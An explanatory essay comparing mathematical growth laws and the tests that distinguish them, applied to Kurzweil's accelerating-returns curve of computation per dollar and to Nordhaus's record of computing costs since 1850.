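# Do long-run trends in computing and productivity accelerate or slow down?

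## Growth laws, and what it takes to tell them apart

Long-run records of technology track one measured quantity, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, over decades or centuries. Engineers use them to plan, economists use them to explain rising living standards, and some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to predict when future machines will be built. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that information technology improves at an ever faster rate. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he uses it to predict that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 humans will merge with machines, multiplying human intelligence a billionfold.

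Yet several of the series behind claims of this kind have slowed, and the question is still open for AI forecasters. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, write that capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration. They have also studied why growth might slow. The question is hard partly because people use "accelerating" for quite different growth laws, and a few decades of data often fit more than one of them.

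Price-performance is computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, for instance a machine's calculations per second divided by its price in dollars of a fixed year. It rises when machines get faster at the same price or cheaper at the same speed.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of an economy's output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Economists often write output as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), with K for capital, L for labour and α for capital's share of income, and solve for A, which is TFP. Nobody observes A directly, so estimates of its history depend on the model, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*. For example, the more growth an economist credits to better-educated workers, the less remains for TFP.

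### Four laws

A hypothetical technology has a level A that starts at 1 and at first grows by 5% a year. Its doubling time is how long A would take to double at its current growth rate, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate, or about 14 years at the start.

Under additive, or linear, growth, a technology's level A rises by the same amount every year, so A = A₀ + bt, where A₀ is the starting level, b the yearly gain and t the number of years. As the level rises, that fixed gain is a smaller percentage of it, so the percentage growth rate falls and the doubling time lengthens. Under exponential growth, A = A₀·e^(gt), the percentage rate g and the doubling time are both constant.

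Growth is superexponential when its doubling time shrinks. In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises exponentially at rate h, which gives A = A₀·exp[(g/h)(e^(ht) − 1)]. The doubling time shrinks by the same percentage each year and never reaches zero. Hyperbolic growth follows A = C/(T − t)^m, where C and m are constants. Its doubling time falls linearly to zero at date T, a finite-time singularity where the formula gives infinity.

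In the table, h is 1% a year and the singularity lies at year 100.

| Law | Formula | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Doubling time at year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 + 0.05t | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 48.5 years |
| Exponential | e^(0.05t) | 1.65 | 3.49 | 12.2 | 13.9 years |
| Double exponential | exp[5(e^(0.01t) − 1)] | 1.69 | 4.14 | 25.6 | 8.4 years |
| Hyperbolic | (1 − 0.01t)^(−5) | 1.69 | 4.21 | 32.0 | 6.9 years |

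On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps upward multiply the level by the same factor, the exponential is a straight line. The additive series starts at the same slope and then flattens. Both superexponential curves bend upward, and the hyperbolic one keeps steepening until it is vertical at year 100. For the first 25 years, the two superexponential curves are within 2% of each other, too close to tell apart by eye. Plotting the inverse, 1/A, helps because it turns a simple hyperbola (m = 1) into a straight line that falls to zero at T. Yakovenko (2025) uses this method in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

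### One equation for all of them

A single equation produces all four laws:

dA/dt = k·R·A^φ

The left side is the technology's gain per year. R is research effort, the effective number of researchers working on the technology, and k is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) determines how the technology's current level affects the size of the next gain. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form for TFP in 1995, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine.

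Suppose first that R is constant. If φ = 0, the gain is the same every year, so growth is additive. If φ = 1, the gain is proportional to the level, so growth is exponential. For values in between, the yearly gain rises but the percentage growth rate falls; with φ = 0.5, the made-up series would reach 5.1 after 50 years. Any φ above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. The hyperbolic row of the table has φ = 1.2, and Yakovenko's simple hyperbola has φ = 2.

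If R grows exponentially at rate n and φ = 1, the percentage growth rate, k·R, also grows exponentially, and the result is double exponential growth. Kurzweil derives his law this way in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In his model, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and to the resources people devote to computing, and those resources grow exponentially. He also works out the hyperbolic case, but sets it aside because infinite knowledge is hard to reconcile with finite matter and energy, and because he reads the data as double exponential.

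If φ is below 1 and effort R grows exponentially at rate n, A's growth also becomes exponential, at n/(1 − φ) a year. A's percentage growth rate is k·R·A^(φ−1), which rises as R grows and falls as A grows. These effects balance when A grows at n/(1 − φ), so growth slows if it is above that rate and speeds up if it is below.

The same exponential can come from easy ideas or from rising effort. With φ = 1 and a constant workforce, technology grows by 5% a year for ever. With φ = 0 and a workforce that grows by 5% a year, technology also follows e^(0.05t) exactly, but sustaining 5% growth after 50 years takes twelve times as many researchers. The two series would be identical until that workforce stopped growing. If it stopped at year 50, technology would reach only 43 by year 100, compared with 148 for φ = 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports rising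 effort across a range of industries and falling research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effort.

Finding out which case applies requires measuring R, which is difficult. Erdil and colleagues note that for computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs or all researchers on game-playing programs anywhere, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster. They also put an exponent on R, since doubling the number of researchers working at once may not double progress. They add that in many practical cases, no candidate measure of effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. This is a reason to be cautious about any precise value of φ.

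AI systems now do some of the research, so recent AI forecasts let R rise with A. If R is proportional to A^s, the yearly gain is proportional to A^(φ+s), and growth is hyperbolic whenever φ + s exceeds 1, even if φ alone is well below 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth explodes once this feedback, including the extra research that a richer economy pays for, outweighs diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, with software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, they get a singularity within six years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a similar model and conclude from a rough calibration that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

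A chart of past progress may not settle that disagreement. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a system can enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible.

### Tests

The simplest test compares average growth rates between periods. In the first and second halves of the 50 years of made-up data, the additive series grows by 3.2% and then 1.8% a year, the exponential by 5% in both, and the hyperbolic by 5.8% and then 8.1%. The test distinguishes slowing from accelerating growth well enough, but it does not identify the growth law, since the double exponential's rates of 5.7% and 7.3% are similar to the hyperbolic's. In a noisy series, the result can also depend on the year chosen for the split.

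A trend break is a date at which the growth rate changes and stays changed. Two exponentials that meet at a break can look like continuous acceleration, even though the growth rate is constant within each. An analyst can estimate the date of the break from the data, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) did in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments by hand can tell whatever story they like. They still expect such a model to forecast poorly, because once it allows two trends, nothing rules out a third.

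One-off jumps also make growth laws harder to tell apart. The chess program Stockfish improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A jump like that raises average growth over any period that contains it, but it need not change the growth rate afterwards.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit better than a rigid one, so a fair comparison has to charge for the extra parameters. Statisticians do this with information criteria, of which two are common:

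AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of parameters, N the number of data points, and L the likelihood, roughly the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. A trend break adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 40 data points, the model with a break gets a better BIC than a single exponential only if it makes the data more than 40 times as probable. For AIC, a factor of about seven is enough.

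Hold-out tests are stricter because they fit each curve to the early part of a series and check it against the later part. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) fits a straight line and an exponential to American TFP for 1947–1983 and compares both with the data for 1984–2019, which the straight line predicts much better. The paper also runs a rolling version, in which each model forecasts TFP ten years ahead from every starting year and is scored by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A hold-out test offers no protection against a trend break after the cut-off. Neither of the paper's models could predict the faster growth that began in the 1930s.

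Jones and colleagues show how much data it takes to tell exponential growth from linear growth, using a series that starts out growing by 2% a year and has a measurement error of 1% of its starting level. As a fraction of that level, the gap between the exponential and the straight line is roughly (gt)²/2, where g is the initial growth rate and t is the number of years. The gap reaches twice the error after about ten years, but only if the analyst knows the initial growth rate exactly. An analyst who has to estimate it can tilt the line to follow the curve, and then the largest gap takes about 25 years to reach the same size. Ten or fifteen years of data are therefore weak evidence for either law at growth rates like these, though fewer years are needed for technologies that grow faster.

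### Good fits and bad forecasts

Even a curve that passes these tests may forecast badly. Nagy and colleagues fitted four growth laws to each of their records and found that the curves were close together over the years with data but diverged widely when extrapolated. The made-up series behave the same way. The double exponential and the hyperbola differ by 2% at year 25. At year 75 the double exponential is at 266 and the hyperbola at 1,024. At year 100 the double exponential is at about 5,400 and the hyperbola is infinite.

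World population is a real case with a long enough record to judge. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates spanning some 2,000 years, and their curve went to infinity in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993. Yakovenko, who fits his own hyperbola to newer data, dates the departure to after 2000. Either way, a hyperbola in effect passed a hold-out test for about three decades and then failed, with world population at 8.06 billion in 2023.

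The estimated date of the singularity also varies widely. Yakovenko describes earlier fits to data up to 2000 that assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. A small change in the exponent was enough to accommodate each date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit with a date around 2100. Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 has its singularity in 3130, while his curve for 1700 to 2000 has it in 2030. He attributes the break in the trend around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution.

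Another weakness of hyperbolic fits is that they don't show when the law will fail. It must fail at some point before T, because no physical quantity can reach infinity.

### The choice of scale

Whether a series accelerates also depends on the scale. In plain units, the exponential in the table accelerates, gaining 0.05 a year at the start and 0.61 a year by year 50. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, by 0.05 every year. A double exponential still accelerates on a log scale, because its logarithm is, up to a constant, an ordinary exponential. The exponent φ also changes with the scale, from 1 for an exponential series to 0 for its logarithm, so a value of φ describes a technology only if the scale is specified.

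This does little harm with dollars, transistors or operations per second, because their ratios have a plain meaning, but it causes problems for an index without a natural unit. On the Elo scale for chess players, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains a fixed number of points each year therefore improves linearly in points and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per AI model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, has the same problem, so whether its growth counts as steady or accelerating depends on the choice of scale.

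Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure for which exponentially growing research inputs should eventually produce exponentially growing output. They concede that it may be unclear whether this is the raw series, its logarithm or its exponential. This rule suits a modeller who already accepts the equation, but it cannot count as evidence that the equation holds.

The finding that ideas are getting harder to find has the same problem. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' work, grants that ideas get harder to find on the scale they use, but asks why that scale should be the benchmark. The question is fair, because in the example with φ = 0 and a growing workforce, research productivity falls twelvefold in 50 years even though each researcher adds the same absolute amount as at the start.

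Smoothly changing an axis's scale can straighten any steadily rising curve, but it cannot remove a sharp kink. A trend break in an index is therefore better evidence of a real change than slow curvature is, provided the data are dense enough to show that the kink is sharp.

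## Kurzweil's curve of computation per dollar

Computing power has a natural unit, unlike an index of AI capability, so a claim that it accelerates is easier to check. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The points curve upward on a logarithmic axis, which he interprets as double exponential growth.

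### Five kinds of hardware

The curve covers five successive types of machine: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US Census, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers, and personal computers with integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that each type follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off as engineers run out of ways to improve it. A new type then takes over, so the combined curve keeps rising. On this view, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is only the fifth S-curve. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

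The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept the chart up to date. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), he traces how the lead in price-performance passed from ordinary processors to graphics processing units (GPUs) and then to chips made for neural networks. All of these are still integrated circuits, so the sixth type of hardware has yet to take over.

Kurzweil states that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He also gives a fitted formula:

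calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years by 2024.

### The derivation

Kurzweil explains the bend with a feedback loop. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that faster computers help engineers learn faster, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

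dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t)

which is ordinary exponential growth. The feedback alone does not make the doubling time shrink.

To get the second exponential, he adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows with speed times resources:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

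The percentage growth rate of V is c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to N. If N stops growing, the growth rate stops rising and the curve becomes exponential again.

The final expression in the 2001 essay mistakenly has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²), so the growth rate rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has the correct solution. It also gives a second argument for the double exponential, one that doesn't require growing resources, in which knowledge benefits from a network effect, like an internet whose value rises as n·log(n) with its number of users n. Kurzweil does not separately measure that effect for computer design.

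A bigger problem is that the main derivation fits the formula badly. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about 1.2% a year. Taken literally, the model requires that the resources devoted to computing also rose only 3.4-fold in that century. Kurzweil puts them at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, so the model would need roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the industry barely existed. The obvious repair is to assume that doubling the resources less than doubles the growth rate. But with diminishing returns, the double exponential no longer follows automatically. If the diminishing returns are to knowledge itself (φ below 1 in the equation of the previous section), exponentially growing resources lead in the long run to plain exponential growth.

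### The forecast after 2000

Kurzweil fitted the curve to twentieth-century machines, so data on later machines can test its predictions. The formula implies that computation per dollar would grow 9-million-fold between 2000 and 2024, with an average doubling time of just over one year. His stated doubling times imply even faster growth. If the doubling time fell from three years around 1930 to one year in 2000 and kept shrinking by the same percentage each year, it would be about eight months by 2025.

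In a recent talk, Kurzweil put calculations per second per dollar at 0.0000007 for 1939, 130 billion for a Google machine and half a trillion for a newly released Nvidia chip. If the Nvidia chip dates from 2024, $1,000 bought 5 × 10^14 calculations per second that year. The curve's value for 2024 is 2.3 × 10^16, which is 46 times higher, or about 25 times higher after adjusting for inflation since 2000.

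| Period | Doubling time Kurzweil stated | Average on his fitted curve | Average from his later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | 2.8 years | |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | 2.0 years | |
| 1966–2000 | 1 year by the end | 1.5 years | |
| 2000–2024 | | 1.0 years | 1.1–1.4 years |
| 1939–2024 | | 1.45 years | 1.4–1.5 years |

The range for 2000–2024 comes from uncertainty about the starting level. The average doubling time is 1.3 to 1.4 years if growth is measured from the curve's value for 2000, but the curve was probably too high by then. Kurzweil writes in the essay that the industry was adding one million instructions per second per $1,000 every day. Together with yearly doubling, that implies a level of about half a billion instructions per second per $1,000, a fifth of the curve's value. Starting from this lower level, the average doubling time is 1.1 to 1.2 years. So part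 of the 46-fold gap existed before the forecast began, and growth since then has been only moderately slower than forecast.

Over the whole period from 1939, the average doubling time in the data almost exactly matches the curve's. The match is partly luck, because the 1939 machine also lay well below the curve. A tenfold error in that machine's value would change the average by only a month. An 85-year average is a poor way to detect a change in the last 20 years.

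These figures also favor the forecast, because the early points are complete machines while the Nvidia point is a chip, and recent chips get much of their speed from using numbers with fewer bits. If calculations are kept at 32 bits, the best-value graphics card of 2023 in the forum discussion below gives an average doubling time of 1.2 to 1.5 years since about 2000.

### Tuomi's objections

Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) disputes the semiconductor record that underlies much of the later part of the curve. He argues that Moore's law was never valid, and so is not about to end. Kurzweil had already offered answers to much of this criticism in his 2001 essay.

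Tuomi first objects that people keep changing what Moore's law measures. In 1965 Gordon Moore wrote about the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, which he thought doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips manufacturers could make, and to a doubling every two years. By the 1980s people described the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. In the 1990s they applied the same 18 months to processor power, and then to computing power at a fixed cost. Kurzweil answers that transistor counts are the wrong measure because buyers care about speed per dollar, which also reflects improvements in computer design that transistor counts leave out.

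Even with the definition settled, the rate is in dispute. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising Tuomi, writes that the data tend to show a doubling time nearer to three years, whichever version one picks. Kurzweil has put the halving time for the cost of a transistor cycle (one switch of one transistor) at 1.1 years, or one year once design improvements are included. Over 25 years, doubling every three years gives growth of about 320-fold, while doubling every year gives 34-million-fold, so at least one side must be badly wrong about the quantity Kurzweil plots. In his own figures since 2000, the doubling time is much closer to one year than to three.

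Tuomi also objects to how people select the evidence. For example, Moore explained in 1975 that chips had grown 20-fold in area and 32-fold in density since 1959, which accounts for a 640-fold rise in components. His 1965 prediction required about a 65,000-fold rise. He attributed the missing factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", and based his calculation on a chip with 64,000 components, although the device he cited held 16,384 bits. Kurzweil can grant all of this, since he treats Moore's law as one of five S-curves and expects it to fail. The weakness of this defence is that no slowdown in a single type of hardware can count against him, because he can always say that the next type is due. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, thinks the combined curve will level off too, because every natural process that starts out exponential does.

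The choice of machines and dates matters for Kurzweil's chart too. Its point for 1900 is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. As William Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, neither of Babbage's machines was built in his lifetime, so their speed and price are guesses. The fitted formula depends directly on the 1900 value, and raising that value tenfold, with the constant 11 unchanged, lowers the forecast for 2023 about ninefold. Kurzweil usually argues, as he does for his estimates of the brain, that errors of this size move the dates by only a few years. That is true here, since the curve would reach 10^16 calculations per second in 2026 instead of 2023.

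In hindsight, the strongest objection seems to be economic. Tuomi argues that chips improved so quickly because the industry could sell nearly everything it learned to make, and that these conditions were changing. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially but doesn't explain why that growth should continue. If Tuomi is right about demand, this second exponential is the doubtful part of Kurzweil's model.

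### The 2023 defence

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Kurzweil's curve against newer studies that find longer doubling times. For example, the research group AI Impacts found a doubling time of 3.7 years for the better-value hardware up to early 2017, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. The post argues that such studies cover a single type of hardware, somewhere along its S-curve, and so miss the jumps between types. It adds that anyone who had extrapolated an exponential for a decade, at any point in the last hundred years, would have underestimated the growth.

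The post adds one point to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which performs 21.4 trillion operations per second for $270, and treats it as on trend. That trend is a curve fitted by eye, with a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. The card's computation per dollar is about 1/140 of the value given by Kurzweil's published formula.

One reply, from an AI researcher who used to design chips, goes to the heart of the matter. He looked up how long each hundredfold improvement in performance per dollar had taken. Kurzweil's formula gives a prediction for the same intervals:

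| Hundredfold gain starting in | Time it took | Time on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 6 years | 7.9 years |
| 2003 | 9 years | 7.4 years |
| 2012 | 11 years | 6.6 years |

The doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's curve implies that it should have shortened. This evidence is limited because it covers only three intervals and the record-holders are different kinds of machine. But the comparison does not depend on the curve's level in 2000, and it spans the move from processors to GPUs, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to one technology reaching the end of its S-curve. It also contradicts the claim that exponential forecasts are too low, since anyone who extrapolated the pace of 1997–2003 would have overestimated later computation per dollar.

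Other commenters raised physical limits. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and deleting a bit takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), though overcoming thermal noise may in practice take perhaps a hundred times more. The post's writer answered that the curve is about price, and prices can fall even if chips stop improving. High profit margins leave some room for this, and one commenter cited reports that profit made up 80–90% of the price of Nvidia's chips. But cutting such a margin would raise computation per dollar only once, by up to about tenfold. The chip designer added that AMD, which makes the card in the post, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on revenue of $23 billion, and so had little room to cut prices.

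The post also forecasts a gain by 2030 of "something closer to" 1,000-fold on the superexponential, compared with roughly 10-fold on an exponential. The larger number looks too high even on the post's assumptions, as Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold for those seven years. (The writer called the number rough and later guessed that the gain would be at least 100-fold.) Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the AI chips sold in each quarter improved from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025, a factor of 2.5. A 10-fold gain in seven years implies the same factor by that date, while Kurzweil's formula implies about 9. Epoch AI tracks the average chip sold rather than the best bargain, but its estimates so far match the exponential forecast, which the post rejected.

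### What counts as a calculation

A chip can do more operations per second when the numbers it uses have fewer bits. Neural networks work well with such numbers, so chipmakers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and even 4 bits. A chart that compares a 32-bit machine from 2000 with an 8-bit chip from 2023 counts the change of format as if it were faster hardware.

According to figures in the forum discussion, Nvidia's H100 performs at most 67 trillion general-purpose 32-bit operations per second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit ones in its specialised matrix units. The second figure is 59 times the first, a difference equal to more than five years of progress on Kurzweil's curve, but it also assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. The post's comparison table mixes the formats. It labels the AMD card's speed as 8-bit, although the text calls the same speed single-precision,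 meaning 32-bit. It also labels a 32-bit speed as 8-bit for Nvidia's RTX 4090, whose 8-bit speed is at least eight times the number listed.

Kurzweil's recent figures probably have this problem too. Google's TPU v5e chip performs 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that by a price of about $3,000 gives 130 billion per dollar, the number in his talk.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids mixing number lengths by using 32-bit speeds throughout, but this understates how fast a modern chip runs AI. Both choices are reasonable for different questions. The gain from shorter numbers is real for someone who wants to run a neural network, but it is a weak basis for extrapolation, because engineers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and can halve the length only twice more.

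### Matching the brain

Kurzweil's dates for brain-scale hardware come directly from the formula. In 2001 he estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computation around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. By 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy as much computation as all human brains combined perform. In 2005 he lowered the estimate for one brain to 10^16 but kept the same dates, since halving the estimate moves them by only about a year.

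He also made an allowance that favours the forecast. From 2000 onward, his projections count the simple operations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Low-precision chips are therefore a fair way to score him, and they still fall short:

| What is bought | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Share of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 32-bit (2023) | 7.9 × 10^13 | 1/126 |
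| Average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1/57 |
| Nvidia chip in Kurzweil's talk | 5 × 10^14 | 1/20 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10^14 | 1/12 |

The second row converts Epoch AI's figures by counting eight bit-operations as one 8-bit calculation. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would roughly halve the gaps, while using the 2001 estimate of the brain's computing capacity would double them.

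Measured in years, the shortfall from Kurzweil's curve is smaller than it looks. The curve predicted that $1,000 would buy 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, the Nvidia chip's figure, by about 2019, so that chip was about five years behind. The average AI chip at the end of 2025 was more than eight years behind. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the average chip would take another ten years to reach 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000.

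The target itself is uncertain. One commenter on the forum post thinks that 200 calculations per second per connection is at least ten times too high, which would bring the RTX 4090 close to the target. Kurzweil's own estimate for a simulation that includes the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection is 10^19, a thousand times higher. He can treat this spread as minor because his curve covers a factor of 1,000 in less than nine years, but growth of 49% a year would take 17 years to cover it.

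Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is subject to these uncertainties and one more. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he compares human brains with the computing hardware produced in a single year, although the argument calls for all the hardware in use. AI Impacts considers this a minor gap if hardware lasts only a few years. It has more trouble seeing why the changes he predicts for the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption.

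## The cost of a computation since 1850

Kurzweil fitted one smooth curve to 49 machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses speeds and prices for 253 devices, with calculation by hand as the baseline, and estimates a separate growth rate for each decade. This makes it a better test of whether computing sped up steadily or in a few jumps. Coyle and Hampton extended this work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). They found a slowdown, but its size depends heavily on which chips and tests are included.

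### How Nordhaus built the series

Nordhaus sets the speed of a person calculating by hand to 1. For early machines he uses a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which measures the information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator is in bits, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A clerk who works with five-digit numbers has a word length of 16.6 bits and, in Nordhaus's data, a memory of 3.3 bits, so the numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16. If the clerk takes 7 seconds to add two numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them, the denominator is 16.1 seconds and the clerk's power is almost exactly 1.

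No single test works for both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus links several measures. He uses addition speed for the earliest devices, a formula calibrated on real programs for about 1945 to 1975, and then benchmark suites, whose tasks by 2000 included chess, file compression and quantum physics. Errors could build up as measures are linked, so he had a colleague time plain additions and multiplications on a Dell computer. Nordhaus reports that the machine was 470 billion times faster than a person on Moravec's formula and 410 billion times faster on the linked index, a negligible gap for a series that spans a factor of trillions.

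Nordhaus counts the cost of owning and running a machine. He assumes that each year the owner bears 10% of the price in interest and 10% in depreciation, spread over 2,000 hours of use, plus operating costs. A $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before electricity and upkeep. These figures are crude, but as long as they stay constant, they affect the level of the series and have almost no effect on its growth rate. Nordhaus then adjusts for inflation with the GDP price index, and in a second version divides by wages instead.

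The levels need some care, because AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that the vertical axis of a chart in his 2001 version appears to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. A mislabelled axis would not affect the growth rates either.

Government statisticians usually measure computer prices with a hedonic index. They regress prices on features such as memory and disk size, and use the estimated value of each feature to work out what a machine of constant quality would cost. Nordhaus rejects this method because the features are inputs, which don't show how fast the machine runs. The model that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used for desktop computers until 2003 included clock speed but no benchmark score. The relevant features also change. Nordhaus could trace only two of the six features that mattered most to users in 1999, performance and memory, back more than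 a few decades.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. The official price index for personal computers fell by 29% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. (Both are logarithmic rates, so a price falling at 69.3% a year halves every year.) Part of the gap arises because people buy computers for more than computing. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell. But Nordhaus estimates that excluding the extras would raise the fall in price over four decades only from 45% to 48% a year. A hedonic index is a good way to measure what a computer is worth to its buyer, but speed per dollar is the natural measure for the price of a computation.

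### Trillions, nearly all of them since 1945

Doing a million standard computations by hand took 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. By 2006, a computer did them for about $0.00000000006. Nordhaus's abstract puts the total improvement between 1.7-trillion-fold and 76-trillion-fold. His main table shows a 2-trillion-fold gain in speed, a 7-trillion-fold gain in computation per dollar, and a 73-trillion-fold gain relative to wages. The last is largest because wages rose about tenfold relative to prices. These gains average 18–21% a year over 156 years, but no period in the record improved at that rate.

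Computing made little progress before the Second World War. The cost of a computation fell about fivefold from hand calculation to the typical machine of 1900–1939. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five. Nordhaus estimates by regression that the cost fell 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0, so the true figure could be zero.

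Only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 have price and performance figures considered reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Even so, a threefold error over 90 years would change the estimated annual growth rate by only about 1.2 percentage points, far too little for growth in the pre-war decades to have been rapid.

A statistical test dates the break to 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Speed improved sooner than cost. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times faster than that of 1900–1939, but the cost per computation fell less than fourfold. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier draft covering 187 devices, found the same pattern, with perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the war and growth near 50% a year after 1940.

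| Period | Fall in cost (logarithmic, % a year) | Computation per dollar, yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 1.01 | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.53 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 2.10 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.84 | 1.1 years |

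### Does one break amount to acceleration?

Whether the decline in the cost of a computation has accelerated depends on how the series is divided into periods. The cost fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards, which looks like acceleration. Measured by decade, however, the rate of decline slowed for thirty years, more than tripled, and then slowed again, whereas a double exponential requires a rate that rises continuously. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies improvement of about 23% a year between 1900 and 1945, when Nordhaus finds almost none, although the two agree closely for 1945–1980.

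The jump in 1985 is the main evidence for acceleration after the war. It is statistically strong, but it may partly reflect a change in the sample. The median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of its 1970s counterpart, presumably because small personal computers had replaced large ones in the data. Nordhaus could not explain the slow decade before the jump. Averaging the slow decade and the fast one gives 48% a year for 1975–1995, close to the 45% of the first post-war decade.

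The remaining figure, 61% for 1995–2006, is only modestly above the others given the measurement error. For 1992–2002, Nordhaus gets growth of 62% a year from his own index and 52% from WorldBench, a set of tests run by a computer magazine. He also applied two benchmarks to the same 30 machines over the same eleven months and got 38% and 24%.
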